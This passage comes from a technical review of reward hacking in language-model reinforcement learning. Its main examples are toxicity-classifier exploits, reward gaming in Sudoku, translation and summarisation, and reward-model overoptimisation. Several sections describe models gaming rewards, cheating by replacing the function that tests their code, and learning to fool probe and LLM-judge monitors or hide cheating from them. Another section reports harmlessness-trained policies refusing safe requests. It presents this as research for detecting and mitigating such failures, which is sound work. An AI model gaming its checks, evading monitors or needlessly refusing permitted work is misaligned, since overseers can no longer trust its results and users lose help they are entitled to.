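Perspective was still in use in 2026, the year it closed. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) used it to score seven models and acknowledged its biases across languages and contexts. *TriEval* (2026), a set of tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, used a model as the judge because an outside service can change between versions. A judge model hosted by a company can also change, so it loses this advantage.

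## How models exploited classifiers, and how to recognise it

Researchers often call three different failures "reward hacking". A policy may collapse onto a few texts, exploit the classifier's errors, or correctly optimise for a target that is too narrow. A more accurate toxicity classifier only prevents the policy from exploiting the classifier's errors.

### Three failures with one name

Distribution collapse can happen even when the classifier makes no mistakes. Without a KL penalty, the model can learn to produce only one harmless sentence because that sentence scores slightly higher than all the others. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish collapse from a misspecified reward.

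Models exploit a classifier's errors. If a classifier gives the sneer "How brave of you to explain that to actual experts" a toxicity score of 0.05, such remarks earn almost the full reward, so training does little to discourage them. Wrongly flagging harmless text also does damage, because training makes that text rarer.

If the target is too narrow, a model can score well with poor output even when the classifier makes no errors. A chatbot that answers every question with "Thank you for your message!" is never toxic, so a perfect toxicity classifier would give it the highest score.

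An experimenter can tell the failures apart by asking people two questions about individual texts and then comparing many texts with one another:

| Failure | Do people find the text toxic? | Do people find it a good continuation? | Variety across many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution collapse | No | Yes | Very low |
| Exploitation of errors | Yes, despite a good score | Either | Either |
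| Target too narrow | No | No | Either |

This test misses harmless text that the policy has stopped producing, because that text no longer appears in the samples people rate. To find it, the experimenter can draw samples from the reference model, pick those that the policy is now much less likely to produce, and ask people whether they are toxic. If most are harmless, the classifier has been penalising the wrong text.

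The same output can result from different failures, depending on the reward. A sentiment classifier that scores gibberish as a positive film review is wrong. A low toxicity score for gibberish is correct, because gibberish isn't rude, so the fault lies in rewarding low toxicity alone. The model can exploit a classifier error here only if the classifier scores gibberish as less toxic than ordinary polite sentences.

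### How small faults in a reward spread

The most detailed demonstration of such failures in text generation doesn't concern toxicity. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, studied models that reach high rewards while producing bad text. They call this reward gaming, because "reward hacking" can also mean tampering with the program that computes the reward. They trace it to three faults in the data from which the reward was learned:

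- **Labelling errors that follow a pattern.** If annotators carelessly mark every long paragraph as effective negotiation, a policy can earn high rewards with long nonsense.
- **Accidental correlations.** The labels may be correct, but the choice of texts or annotators links high rewards to an irrelevant feature, such as a particular phrase or dialect.
- **Gaps in coverage.** If the data contain no examples of some kind of text, the classifier's score for it is little better than a guess.

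Toxicity classifiers can learn from wrong labels, because raters may mistake a dialect for abuse. They can also learn to treat the names of minorities as signs of toxicity, because those names are common in abusive comments. Their training data may also not cover the text they are used to score. Wu and colleagues point out that Perspective was not trained on the output of the model they used it to reward.

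#### Three Sudoku experiments

To measure the damage exactly, Pang and colleagues turned Sudoku into a writing task. The model reads the first 36 to 80 cells of a solved grid, row by row, and writes the rest. A program can check whether the result is valid, so the true quality is known. The reward, however, came from a small classifier that estimated the probability of validity. They trained with REINFORCE and a KL penalty, and planted a different fault in the classifier's data each time:

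| Fault in the classifier's data | Classifier's test accuracy | Average reward during training | Grids that were really valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of grids wrongly labelled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | Rose above 0.8 | Under 15% |
| Almost all invalid grids repeated a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | 0.96 over the first 1,500 steps | 7% |
| Every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | Rose above 0.8 | Under 10% |

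In the first experiment, only 500 of a million grids were mislabelled, and they were the only ones ending in 7. The classifier then accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that Pang and colleagues tried. Its test accuracy did not reveal the problem, because such grids were rare in the test data and mislabelled in the same way. Eventually, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7.

A model given ordinary training on the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, still solved 74.7% of the puzzles. A model trained this way reproduces a fault about as often as the fault occurs in the data. Reinforcement learning instead favours whatever earns a high reward, and writing a 7 was a much easier way to earn it than solving the Sudoku.

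In the second experiment, the policy learned to avoid repeating a number in the last nine cells. Although 92.8% of the grids that passed this superficial test were invalid, they received an average reward of 0.98. In the third experiment, the classifier wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 in 1,000 of those ending in other digits, which it had never seen in training.

#### Translation and summaries

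The same faults appeared in unaltered data. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on expert annotations of translations from Chinese to predict whether each word was free of errors. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as correct. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before this training.

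In another run, the policy favoured the word "conduct", which experts had marked as correct about 95% of the time. It wrote sentences such as "the 66 countries and regions have been able to conduct the evidence". In a further run, it overused "in accordance with". Because the favoured word or phrase varied between runs, banning one could lead the policy to overuse another.

The reward for translation from German was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. Its training data barely covered very repetitive translations, with only 58 out of 247,157. For long sentences, BLEURT gave very repetitive translations an average score of 42.7, slightly above the 42.3 it gave ordinary ones. The policy's long translations grew more repetitive as its BLEURT score rose, even with a large KL penalty.

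For summarisation, the reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to its source. The classifier's training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens, and more than 90% of the trained model's summaries had at most two tokens. Pang and colleagues classify this as a gap in the data's coverage, but the reward was also too narrow. It measured only faithfulness, and a summary with almost no content contains no false claims.

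"Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation" aims to show that reward gaming can happen, not how often it does. The models were small, and the KL coefficient in the Sudoku experiments was chosen to give the highest reward, which makes gaming more likely. Still, the experiments are strong evidence that a classifier's accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide to how reliable it will be as a reward.

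### What happened in detoxification runs

The main reinforcement learning experiments on toxicity contain few clear cases of exploitation. Saleh et al., Faal et al. and Lu et al. don't describe a policy that learned to insult people in ways its classifier missed. The failures they report are mostly repetition and loss of variety.

This is weak evidence that exploitation was absent, because some of the tests couldn't have detected it. Quark and the detoxification experiment in *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used Perspective as both the reward and the test, so text that wrongly scored well in training would score well again in testing. Quark also used human ratings, but too few to rule out rare failures.

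#### Word salad and repetition

Word salad is best known from Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment run, but Abadal Lloret and colleagues also reported it in detoxification without a KL term.

Repetition also appeared in detoxification runs. It occurred in Faal and colleagues' samples from a policy without the KL penalty, and in Quark when the model was trained only on the best-scoring samples. Neither case shows that the classifier was wrong, because repeated harmless words aren't toxic. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues trained a model to generate hostile questions for testing other models, and found that it generated less varied questions when the KL penalty was weaker.

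The clearest exploit in Saleh and colleagues' experiments involved a reward other than toxicity, which a chatbot earned for any reply that contained a question word and a question mark. Trained with word-level REINFORCE, the chatbot soon asked one question over and over. People rated its diversity 2.45 out of 7 and its quality 2.39. With the same reward, the researchers' two-level method scored 4.47 and 3.27, so a reward that is easy to exploit doesn't always lead to exploitation.

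Saleh and colleagues consider the toxicity reward harder to exploit than the question reward. The fall in swearing supports this, but a count of swear words and a simple toxicity classifier are both likely to miss a polite insult.

#### Blandness and silence about groups

The closest parallel in detoxification to the two-token summaries comes from Snell and colleagues' offline experiments, which produced comments that were probably empty. Some chatbots that used safety classifiers in other ways also gave bland responses, though less extreme ones, such as Director's stock apologies.

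The direct evidence that models avoid mentioning identity groups comes from filtering and steering. Lu and colleagues warn that Quark inherits Perspective's biases, but neither they, Saleh and colleagues, nor Faal and colleagues counted how often the policy mentioned each group before and after training. That reinforcement learning causes this avoidance is therefore still a prediction.

#### Hostility in polite words

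Hidden hostility has also mainly been predicted rather than observed. The closest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues' run on mixed comments, where people judged the improvement to be much smaller than the classifier's scores indicated, though the difference could be chance. The danger is real, because research on attacks has shown that reinforcement learning can increase toxicity that classifiers miss.

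An ordinary detoxification run gives a policy little reason to invent polite insults, because harmless text earns just as much. What it can do is leave existing ones in place. Suppose the classifier recognises open hostility but scores polite hostility as harmless, and training removes everything the classifier recognises. The remaining texts keep their old proportions:

| Prompt | Kind of text | Before training | After training |
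|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Openly hostile | 3% | 0% |
| | Politely hostile | 2% | 2.1% |
| | Harmless | 95% | 97.9% |
| Very hostile | Openly hostile | 90% | 0% |
| | Politely hostile | 5% | 50% |
| | Harmless | 5% | 50% |

These invented figures suggest that hidden hostility would hardly change after ordinary prompts but could become common after hostile ones. Total hostility still falls in both cases, from 95% to 50% after the very hostile prompt, but the classifier's scores would show a fall to zero. Human raters should therefore see many continuations of toxic prompts. Lu and colleagues tested Quark on non-toxic prompts.

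### Penalizing cheating with imperfect detectors

More recent experiments directly test what happens when training penalizes behaviour that a detector recognises only some of the time. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model programming problems with a loophole. The model could earn the reward either by solving a problem or by replacing the function that tested its answer. Without a detector, every run ended with the model cheating.

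They then subtracted a penalty whenever a detector flagged an answer. One detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a larger language model acting as a judge. Both were accurate before training, but most runs still ended in cheating because the model learned to produce answers that the detectors misjudged.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so that the detectors were right only 90% or 70% of the time. These did as well as the real detectors or better, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a detector's errors only when they follow a pattern.

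The rewards explain why even a fairly inaccurate detector can work. Runnable code earned 0.5 and passing the tests earned another 3. With a penalty of 3 and a detector that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are:

- cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.80
- trying to solve the problem, with a 35% success rate: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work earns more reward. By the same calculation, cheating becomes the better choice once the detector's accuracy falls below 82.5%, so random errors still do harm, though less than systematic ones.

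Light or infrequent penalties failed to stop the cheating, while heavy ones suppressed it more often but also encouraged the model to focus on the detector's score. With a double-weight penalty proportional to that score, 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them kept the model from changing its activations to fool the probe, but some runs still cheated in ways the probe had never recognised.

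Models cheated less on easier problems because honest attempts earned rewards more often. On the easiest set, only 60% of runs without a detector cheated. For biography writing, Wong and colleagues later combined easier tasks, a stronger judge and a lower flagging threshold. This stopped the model from inventing facts to earn a reward for detail, whereas their first judge had made no difference.

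#### When a penalty hides the behaviour

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a simple mathematical model to work out when a penalty removes cheating and when it only hides it. Cheating earns a reward of 1 and has a cost k, and hiding it costs a further c. If the detector catches open cheating with probability d₁ and hidden cheating with probability d₂, and a caught cheat loses the reward, the average payoffs are

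open cheating = 1 − d₁ − k

hidden cheating = 1 − d₂ − c − k

Hidden cheating therefore has a higher net reward than open cheating when d₁ − d₂ is greater than c. Suppose the detector catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, and both costs are 0.05. The net reward is then 0.05 for open cheating and 0.60 for hidden cheating. On a task the model can't solve honestly, the penalty stops hidden cheating only if the detector catches more than 90% of it.

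Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which two language models received penalties from deception probes. The programs they wrote had to pass a visible test, while further tests stayed hidden. A large gap between the results suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model was cheating:

| Strength of the penalty | Runs with a gap of more than 30 percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 (72%) |
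| 1 | 46 of 86 (53%) |
| 3 | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| 10 | 13 of 90 (14%) |

Large gaps became rarer as the penalty grew, so these runs don't show that penalties made the problem worse. But low probe scores were a poor sign of success. Of the 119 runs with an average score of 0.1 or less, 75 had a gap of more than 10 points. When Hochberg also required a low score on the original model's activations, 67 runs remained, and 33 of them, all with a weak KL penalty, still had such a gap.

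These results apply only partly to toxicity training. In the programming task, cheating earned a reward that the detector had to cancel, whereas a detoxification run does not reward hostility. If a chatbot were also rewarded for pleasing users who enjoy cruel jokes, its training would be much more like Hochberg's model.

### Diagnosis and remedies

Some signs of trouble are visible without any measurement. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert lists stock phrases, hedging, excessive apologies and repetition as typical of chatbots that were trained too hard against a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds rare tokens that a policy repeats because of a quirk in the reward model. Other symptoms appear only in comparisons:

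| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while a second classifier stops reporting improvement | Exploitation of the reward classifier's errors | Have people rate texts on which the classifiers disagree | Stop earlier, or retrain the reward classifier on the policy's own text |
| Both classifiers report less toxicity, but people don't | Errors that the classifiers share | Collect more human ratings, including on toxic prompts | Retrain with new human labels |
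| The same good sentence after many prompts | Distribution collapse | Count different phrases across all samples | Larger KL penalty, or a diversity term that compares samples |
| A phrase repeated within a text | Weak KL penalty, or a phrase that the classifier overrates | Add the phrase to ordinary sentences and see whether their scores improve | Larger KL penalty, a diversity term, or retraining |
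| Gibberish | Weak KL penalty | Measure perplexity and read some samples | Larger KL penalty |
| Bland, empty or irrelevant text | Target too narrow | Ask people whether the text suits the prompt | Add a reward for relevance, or learn one from human comparisons |
| Fewer mentions of a social group | Harmless mentions scored as toxic | Swap group names in identical sentences and compare the scores | Correct the classifier's training data |

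#### Early stopping and the second classifier

Early stopping means keeping a version of the policy from before its exploits became common. Suppose the reward classifier measures average toxicity of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 at four points in training, while a second classifier measures 0.22, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.12. The third version is probably the best choice, although the fourth has the highest reward. Human ratings of samples from both versions would show which is better.

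Hochberg proposes a similar comparison, called the divergence test. If an independent detector catches hidden misbehaviour with probability d₃, the training detector catches it with probability d₂, and it occurs in a share s of cases, then the independent detector should flag an extra share of

(d₃ − d₂) × s

With d₃ = 0.8, d₂ = 0.3 and hidden misbehaviour in 10% of cases, the difference is 5 percentage points. The test assumes that the detectors agree on open misbehaviour and raise no false alarms. Toxicity classifiers differ in which open misbehaviour they flag and in how often they raise false alarms, so an experimenter should first measure how much they disagree on the reference model's text.

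Agreement between the detectors proves little, however, because what a model learns about fooling one can also work on the others. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

A classifier also becomes less independent once an experimenter uses it to decide when to stop training. With enough versions of the model to choose from, one may score well by luck or because it happens to exploit that classifier too. Hochberg therefore recommends a fresh evaluation after choosing a version.

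#### Changing the reward or restricting the policy

Pang and colleagues review several remedies but varied only the KL penalty in their own experiments. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the classifier can score reliably. They note, however, that the original model may itself be repetitive or otherwise poor. They also note that a stronger penalty usually lowers the reward, so an experimenter can't use the reward to choose the penalty's strength and needs some other measure of quality.

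Pang and colleagues consider it effective to collect new human labels for the policy's latest output, retrain the classifier and continue. Bad texts that the classifier rewarded highly then enter its training data with the correct label. In the Sudoku experiment where every training grid ended in 1, even a small sample of the policy's output would have exposed the fault. Collecting new labels is expensive, especially when it requires experts. It also can't correct a bias that the annotators share. For that problem, Pang and colleagues suggest giving the system written principles.

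Another suggestion is to use a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's text from human writing, and to reward text it classifies as human. This should catch obvious gibberish, but the training is difficult to get right. A further suggestion is to learn from a fixed collection of good examples, which gives the policy fewer chances to find the reward's errors.

A diversity term adds a reward for varied text. To discourage repetition, Lu and colleagues used one that multiplies the shares of distinct sequences among all two-word, three-word and four-word sequences in a text. A text without repeated sequences scores 1, while "I love it. I love it. I love it. I love it." scores about 0.03, the product of 3/11, 3/10 and 3/9.

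Like the simpler diversity measure used in testing, this term does not detect when the same sentence recurs after every prompt, and it can give nonsense the maximum score.

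## When a reward model learned from human comparisons does better

Even a perfect toxicity classifier would give the top score to a polite but useless reply. People who compare that reply with a useful one will choose the useful one, so a reward model fitted to their choices can penalize blandness, irrelevance and nonsense as well as insults. However, a reward model costs more to maintain than a classifier, its scores are harder to interpret, and the model being trained can also learn to exploit it.

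### How the two kinds of reward differ

| | Toxicity classifier | Reward model learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Text that people judged | Comments by strangers | The language model's own output |
| Question they answered | Is this toxic? | Which of these is best? |
| Meaning of a score | An estimated probability | Only differences between scores have a meaning |
| As the policy changes | Usually stays frozen | Can be refitted to new output |
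| Human labels | About 18 million ratings for Civil Comments, free for anyone to reuse | 5,000 to 60,000 choices per task in the 2019 experiments |

Ziegler and colleagues first asked people to rate each text from 1 to 10. In principle a rating carries more information than a choice, but even good labellers used the scale differently from one another. When most scores were 7 or 8, careless workers could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training, because labellers got used to the policy's changing output. Comparisons avoid this drift because the labeller sees all the options at once.

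If both replies in a comparison are insults, choosing the milder one doesn't record that both are unacceptable, whereas labeling each reply for toxicity would.

People also disagree about which text is best. When labellers chose the most cheerful of four continuations, two of them picked the same one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time.

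### The comparison loss

For two outputs A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the reward model predicts that a person will choose A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the four-option formula from Ziegler and colleagues' method, reduced to two options. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln P(chosen output)

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Output A suggests blotting the stain with cold water, and output B is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Neither is rude, so a toxicity classifier would barely distinguish them. If the reward model gives A 1.2 and B 0.4, it predicts a 69% chance that the labeller chooses A:

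| Labeller's choice | Loss | Change to r(A) | Change to r(B) | New P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | +0.31 | −0.31 | 81% |
| B | 1.17 | −0.69 | +0.69 | 36% |

The changes are for a step of size 1 applied directly to the two rewards. Real training changes the reward model's parameters, which also affects its scores for similar texts. A surprising choice has more influence than an expected one.

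Adding 10 to the rewards of both outputs in a comparison leaves the reward model's prediction and loss unchanged, so a reward of zero has no meaning in itself. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that rewards for the original language model's output had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but this still provides no equivalent of the 0.5 cut-off for toxicity.

r(A) − r(B) is the log-odds that people prefer A to B. Like log-odds from a toxicity classifier, this reward keeps growing even when one output is already almost certain to be preferred.

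### Human comparisons against a review classifier

Ziegler and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on continuations of passages from novels. They trained one policy with a reward model fitted to 5,000 human choices of the "most positive and happy" continuation, and another with the classifier of Amazon reviews. Three labellers then compared the two policies' continuations of 1,024 new passages, and the majority preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of cases.

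Sampling error is only about 1.3 percentage points, although the researchers didn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. More data made no clear difference. The policy trained on 5,000 choices won 48% of comparisons with one trained on 20,000.

The 77% doesn't measure the benefit of comparisons alone, because the two rewards differed in several other ways. The classifier was trained to predict whether a product review was favourable, and a sentence such as "It arrived early and works perfectly" makes a review favourable but adds little joy to a scene in a novel. The labellers were also told to reject sexually explicit or offensive text, which the classifier wasn't trained to penalize. In addition, the people who judged the test came from the same workforce that had supplied the training choices, a practice that Ziegler and colleagues themselves call "perilous".

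A fairer test would have the same workers label individual continuations as happy or unhappy, and train a classifier on those labels. Without that test, the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a few thousand judgements about the relevant text and question can be more useful than a large dataset about something else. Toxicity classifiers have a milder mismatch between training data and use when they learn from news comments and then score continuations or chatbot replies.

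The mock-sentiment simulation removes these differences because the review classifier also stands in for the labeller, so its score defines what counts as good. Learning from 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices worked nearly as well there as using the classifier's score directly. Learning from choices therefore loses little if the choices are consistent, as these always were.

The human sentiment task needed only 5,000 choices, even though real labellers are much less consistent than a classifier. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the simulation required the policy to score highly on one particular classifier, quirks included, while the human test only required people to like the result. Ziegler and colleagues also point out that pretrained language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

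### The summariser that copied

Summarisation was harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices for each of two datasets, Reddit posts and news articles, and the trained policies learned to copy whole sentences:

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences copied from the source | 71% | 98% |
| Summaries that the researchers judged accurate | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
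| Preferred to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred to the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

Copying is a sensible way to be accurate, and the instructions penalized false statements but didn't mention copying. The policy also copied selectively. It reused the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "so".

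The preference for copied text over human-written summaries is more worrying. OpenAI's account of the project explains that labellers wanted to work quickly, and that checking for copying is faster than checking whether a summary is good. The researchers disagreed with the labellers' choices, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the main message.

The reward model may have predicted the labellers' choices very well, but the choices themselves were flawed, so a more accurate reward model would have rewarded copying just as much. Toxicity classifiers have a similar problem when raters mistake a dialect for abuse, but judging overall quality gives raters more opportunities to take shortcuts.

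Updating the reward model during training didn't solve this. In the main runs, Ziegler and colleagues refitted it 19 times with people's choices on the policy's latest output. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained with a frozen reward model in 64% of cases for Reddit and 65% for news. But the people making the new choices used the same shortcut. The system also needed labels back within about half an hour, which made poor labeling hard to catch. The researchers recommended collecting labels in large batches between training runs instead.

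### How far training can push a learned reward

Reward models also make errors in predicting people's choices. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy exploits those errors. (This Gao is not the author of the experiments with web addresses.)

Measuring real quality throughout many training runs would take an enormous number of human comparisons. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" therefore treated the scores of a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true quality. The gold model chose the better output in 100,000 pairs. The paper then fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to these choices and trained policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy score continued to increase.

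The gold score depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly exploitation erodes it. Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α stayed about the same. This example uses invented values, with α = 0.9:

| KL in nats | d | Gold score, β = 0.30 | Gold score, β = 0.25 |
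|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.09 | 2.49 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.09 | 3.24 |
| 225 | 15 | 1.31 | 3.34 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.03 | 3.02 |

Setting the slope of the curve to zero puts the peak at

KL = e^(2 × (α/β − 1))

That is about 55 nats with β = 0.30 and 181 nats with β = 0.25. A modest improvement in the reward model more than triples how far the policy can safely move. An experimenter therefore can't reuse a KL target from another project, because the best target depends strongly on the reward model.

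#### What the curve implies for the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues trained most policies without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of different strengths, the gold score at a given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalties made the policy stop diverging earlier, much as ending training sooner would. They also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and real improvement.

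On this evidence, a KL penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak but can't raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The result is consistent with the gibberish in earlier unpenalised runs, since stopping those runs early might have kept the text readable.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods. Another way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or only 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same improvement. The curve for best-of-n is also different:

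gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

#### More comparisons and fresher ones

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data improved the gold score, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't help.

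The fitted curve also suggests why refreshing a reward model helps. In the example with β = 0.30, one run to d = 10 gets a gold score of 2.09. If the experimenter refits the reward model halfway, each half covers a distance of 5 and gains 2.09, for a total of 4.17. In general, splitting a run into k equal stages adds β × d × ln k to the gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

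Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with quality judged by GPT-4. The effect of data size is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no formula for its effect.

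The gold model's labels never rely on a shortcut, so these experiments leave out failures such as the copying summariser. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it omits this gap between labels and what people want.

### Harmlessness comparisons take over from toxicity scores

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used human comparisons in place of toxicity scores in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They asked crowd workers to provoke a 52-billion-parameter model into harmful replies, such as helping plan a bank robbery or using toxic language. At each turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and training treated the other as better.

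This produced about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. In other conversations, people asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, which produced 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. A single reward model learned from both sets, so its score covered insults, dangerous advice and ordinary usefulness.

The reward model detected some of what a safety classifier would. It scored harmful replies significantly lower than harmless ones in conversations where Xu and colleagues had people provoke other chatbots. Policies trained on comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness were much harder to provoke into harmful replies than policies trained on helpfulness alone.

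#### Too much caution

Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the data. Because workers always continued the conversation with the more harmful reply, the data contained many bad answers and few thoughtful responses to harmful requests. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was enough to get a high harmlessness score.

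They reduced the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests. They also suggested having workers choose the best reply, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful. Human comparisons can therefore reward blandness too if workers judge only harm.

The KL penalty could have done little to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001, and the divergence was usually below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

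To check whether a policy was exploiting errors in its reward model, they split the comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained the policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. This test misses errors that both reward models share, as would a test using two toxicity classifiers trained on similar labels.

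For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues showed workers new policies roughly once a week and added the resulting comparisons to the helpfulness data. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, workers clearly preferred a policy trained on a mix of old and new comparisons to one trained only on old ones. The reward model correctly predicted 74% of comparisons from the original model but only 67% of those from the newest policies, probably because good replies are difficult to rank.

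#### What was lost in transparency

A toxicity score of 0.9 is meant to indicate that most readers would call the reply toxic. A reward of −1.3 from Bai and colleagues' model means only that people would probably prefer a reply with a higher score. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether the reply scored low because of an insult, a factual error or an unhelpful refusal.

The reward model also can't be checked against a written standard, because Bai and colleagues deliberately let workers decide for themselves what was harmful. When the team first reviewed its workforce, about 20 people had supplied around 80% of the data. Researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, where random guessing would give 50%.

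A toxicity classifier also gives no reasons for its scores and reproduces its raters' biases. But an experimenter can test a narrow claim about it, such as that changing "Christian" to "Muslim" in a harmless sentence raises the toxicity score. If the same swap changes a reward model's score, the result is harder to interpret because more judgements contribute to that score.

Anthropic soon changed its approach in *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, using human comparisons only for helpfulness. A language model compared replies for harmfulness, guided by written principles, which made part of the standard explicit again.

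### The case for fixed scorers

Human comparisons are most useful for qualities that people recognise easily but can't write down as rules, such as whether an answer suits the question. They also help when the policy's output no longer resembles an existing classifier's training data.

A fixed scorer is the better choice when the target is narrow and easy to recognise. It can score millions of samples with little effort, while each new human comparison takes someone's time. If the experimenter keeps a copy, it will give the same text the same score years later, so another group can repeat the experiment without hiring the same labellers. Researchers can also test it on as many sentences as they like before training starts.

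Research on human feedback depends on these advantages. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier to find out how many choices a reward model needs for training, and Gao and colleagues could measure over-optimisation only because they used a fixed model in place of human labellers.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, combined a learned reward with an explicit one. At OpenAI, they divided good behaviour into yes/no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's values". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

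R = reward model's score + Σ wᵢ × φᵢ

where φᵢ is one of the grader's estimates, or a combination of them, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights depend on whether the assistant should refuse, comply, or respond with sympathy, as it should to someone considering self-harm.

Suppose a user asks for malware. A reward model that has learned only about helpfulness gives working malware 2.0 and a refusal 0.5. Let the statement "refuses" have a weight of 1.0 and "complies" a weight of −2.5:

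| Reply | Reward model | P(refuses) | P(complies) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| Malware | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.98 | −0.42 |

To find the weights, a program adjusts them until the better reply in each pair leads by at least 1 point. The loss for a pair is

max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply))

In this example the refusal leads by 1.82, so the loss is zero. A language model wrote the example replies used to fit the weights, and the fitting took minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, to check and improve the grader's instructions.

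Sparrow had also used a separate score for each rule, but its rule classifier learned from more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. Mu and colleagues include a statement for illogical replies. Their example, "Lets talk about something else. Do you like pizza?", is almost exactly the response that BlenderBot's safety training had taught.

#### Results

Researchers on the team judged replies from three versions of a large model without knowing which was which. F1 combines the two percentages:

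| Training | Replies without disallowed content (%) | Safe requests not refused (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons added | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards added | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards had the best balance, but their small lead over helpfulness training alone could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on unsafe requests from real users. Llama Guard 2, a classifier that was not used in training, classified 85.7% of replies as safe with helpfulness training alone, 95.2% with rule-based rewards and 98.8% with human safety comparisons. Human comparisons therefore produced the safest model, but it also made many more needless refusals.

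An earlier version trained on human comparisons refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the comparison sets for safe requests contained a bad refusal, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing could be wrong. These safety comparisons made up 1% of its training data. The team found the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished, and had to add refusals to the data and train again. With rule-based rewards, a researcher can see which statement lowered a score and correct the grader's instructions, and the correction applies immediately to every reply.

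The grader has to be capable, as its average accuracy fell from 94% with the largest model to 44% with the smallest. It also passes on its own biases. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay, and recommend combining rules with human comparisons for those tasks.

### Automatically checked rewards and pleasing the grader

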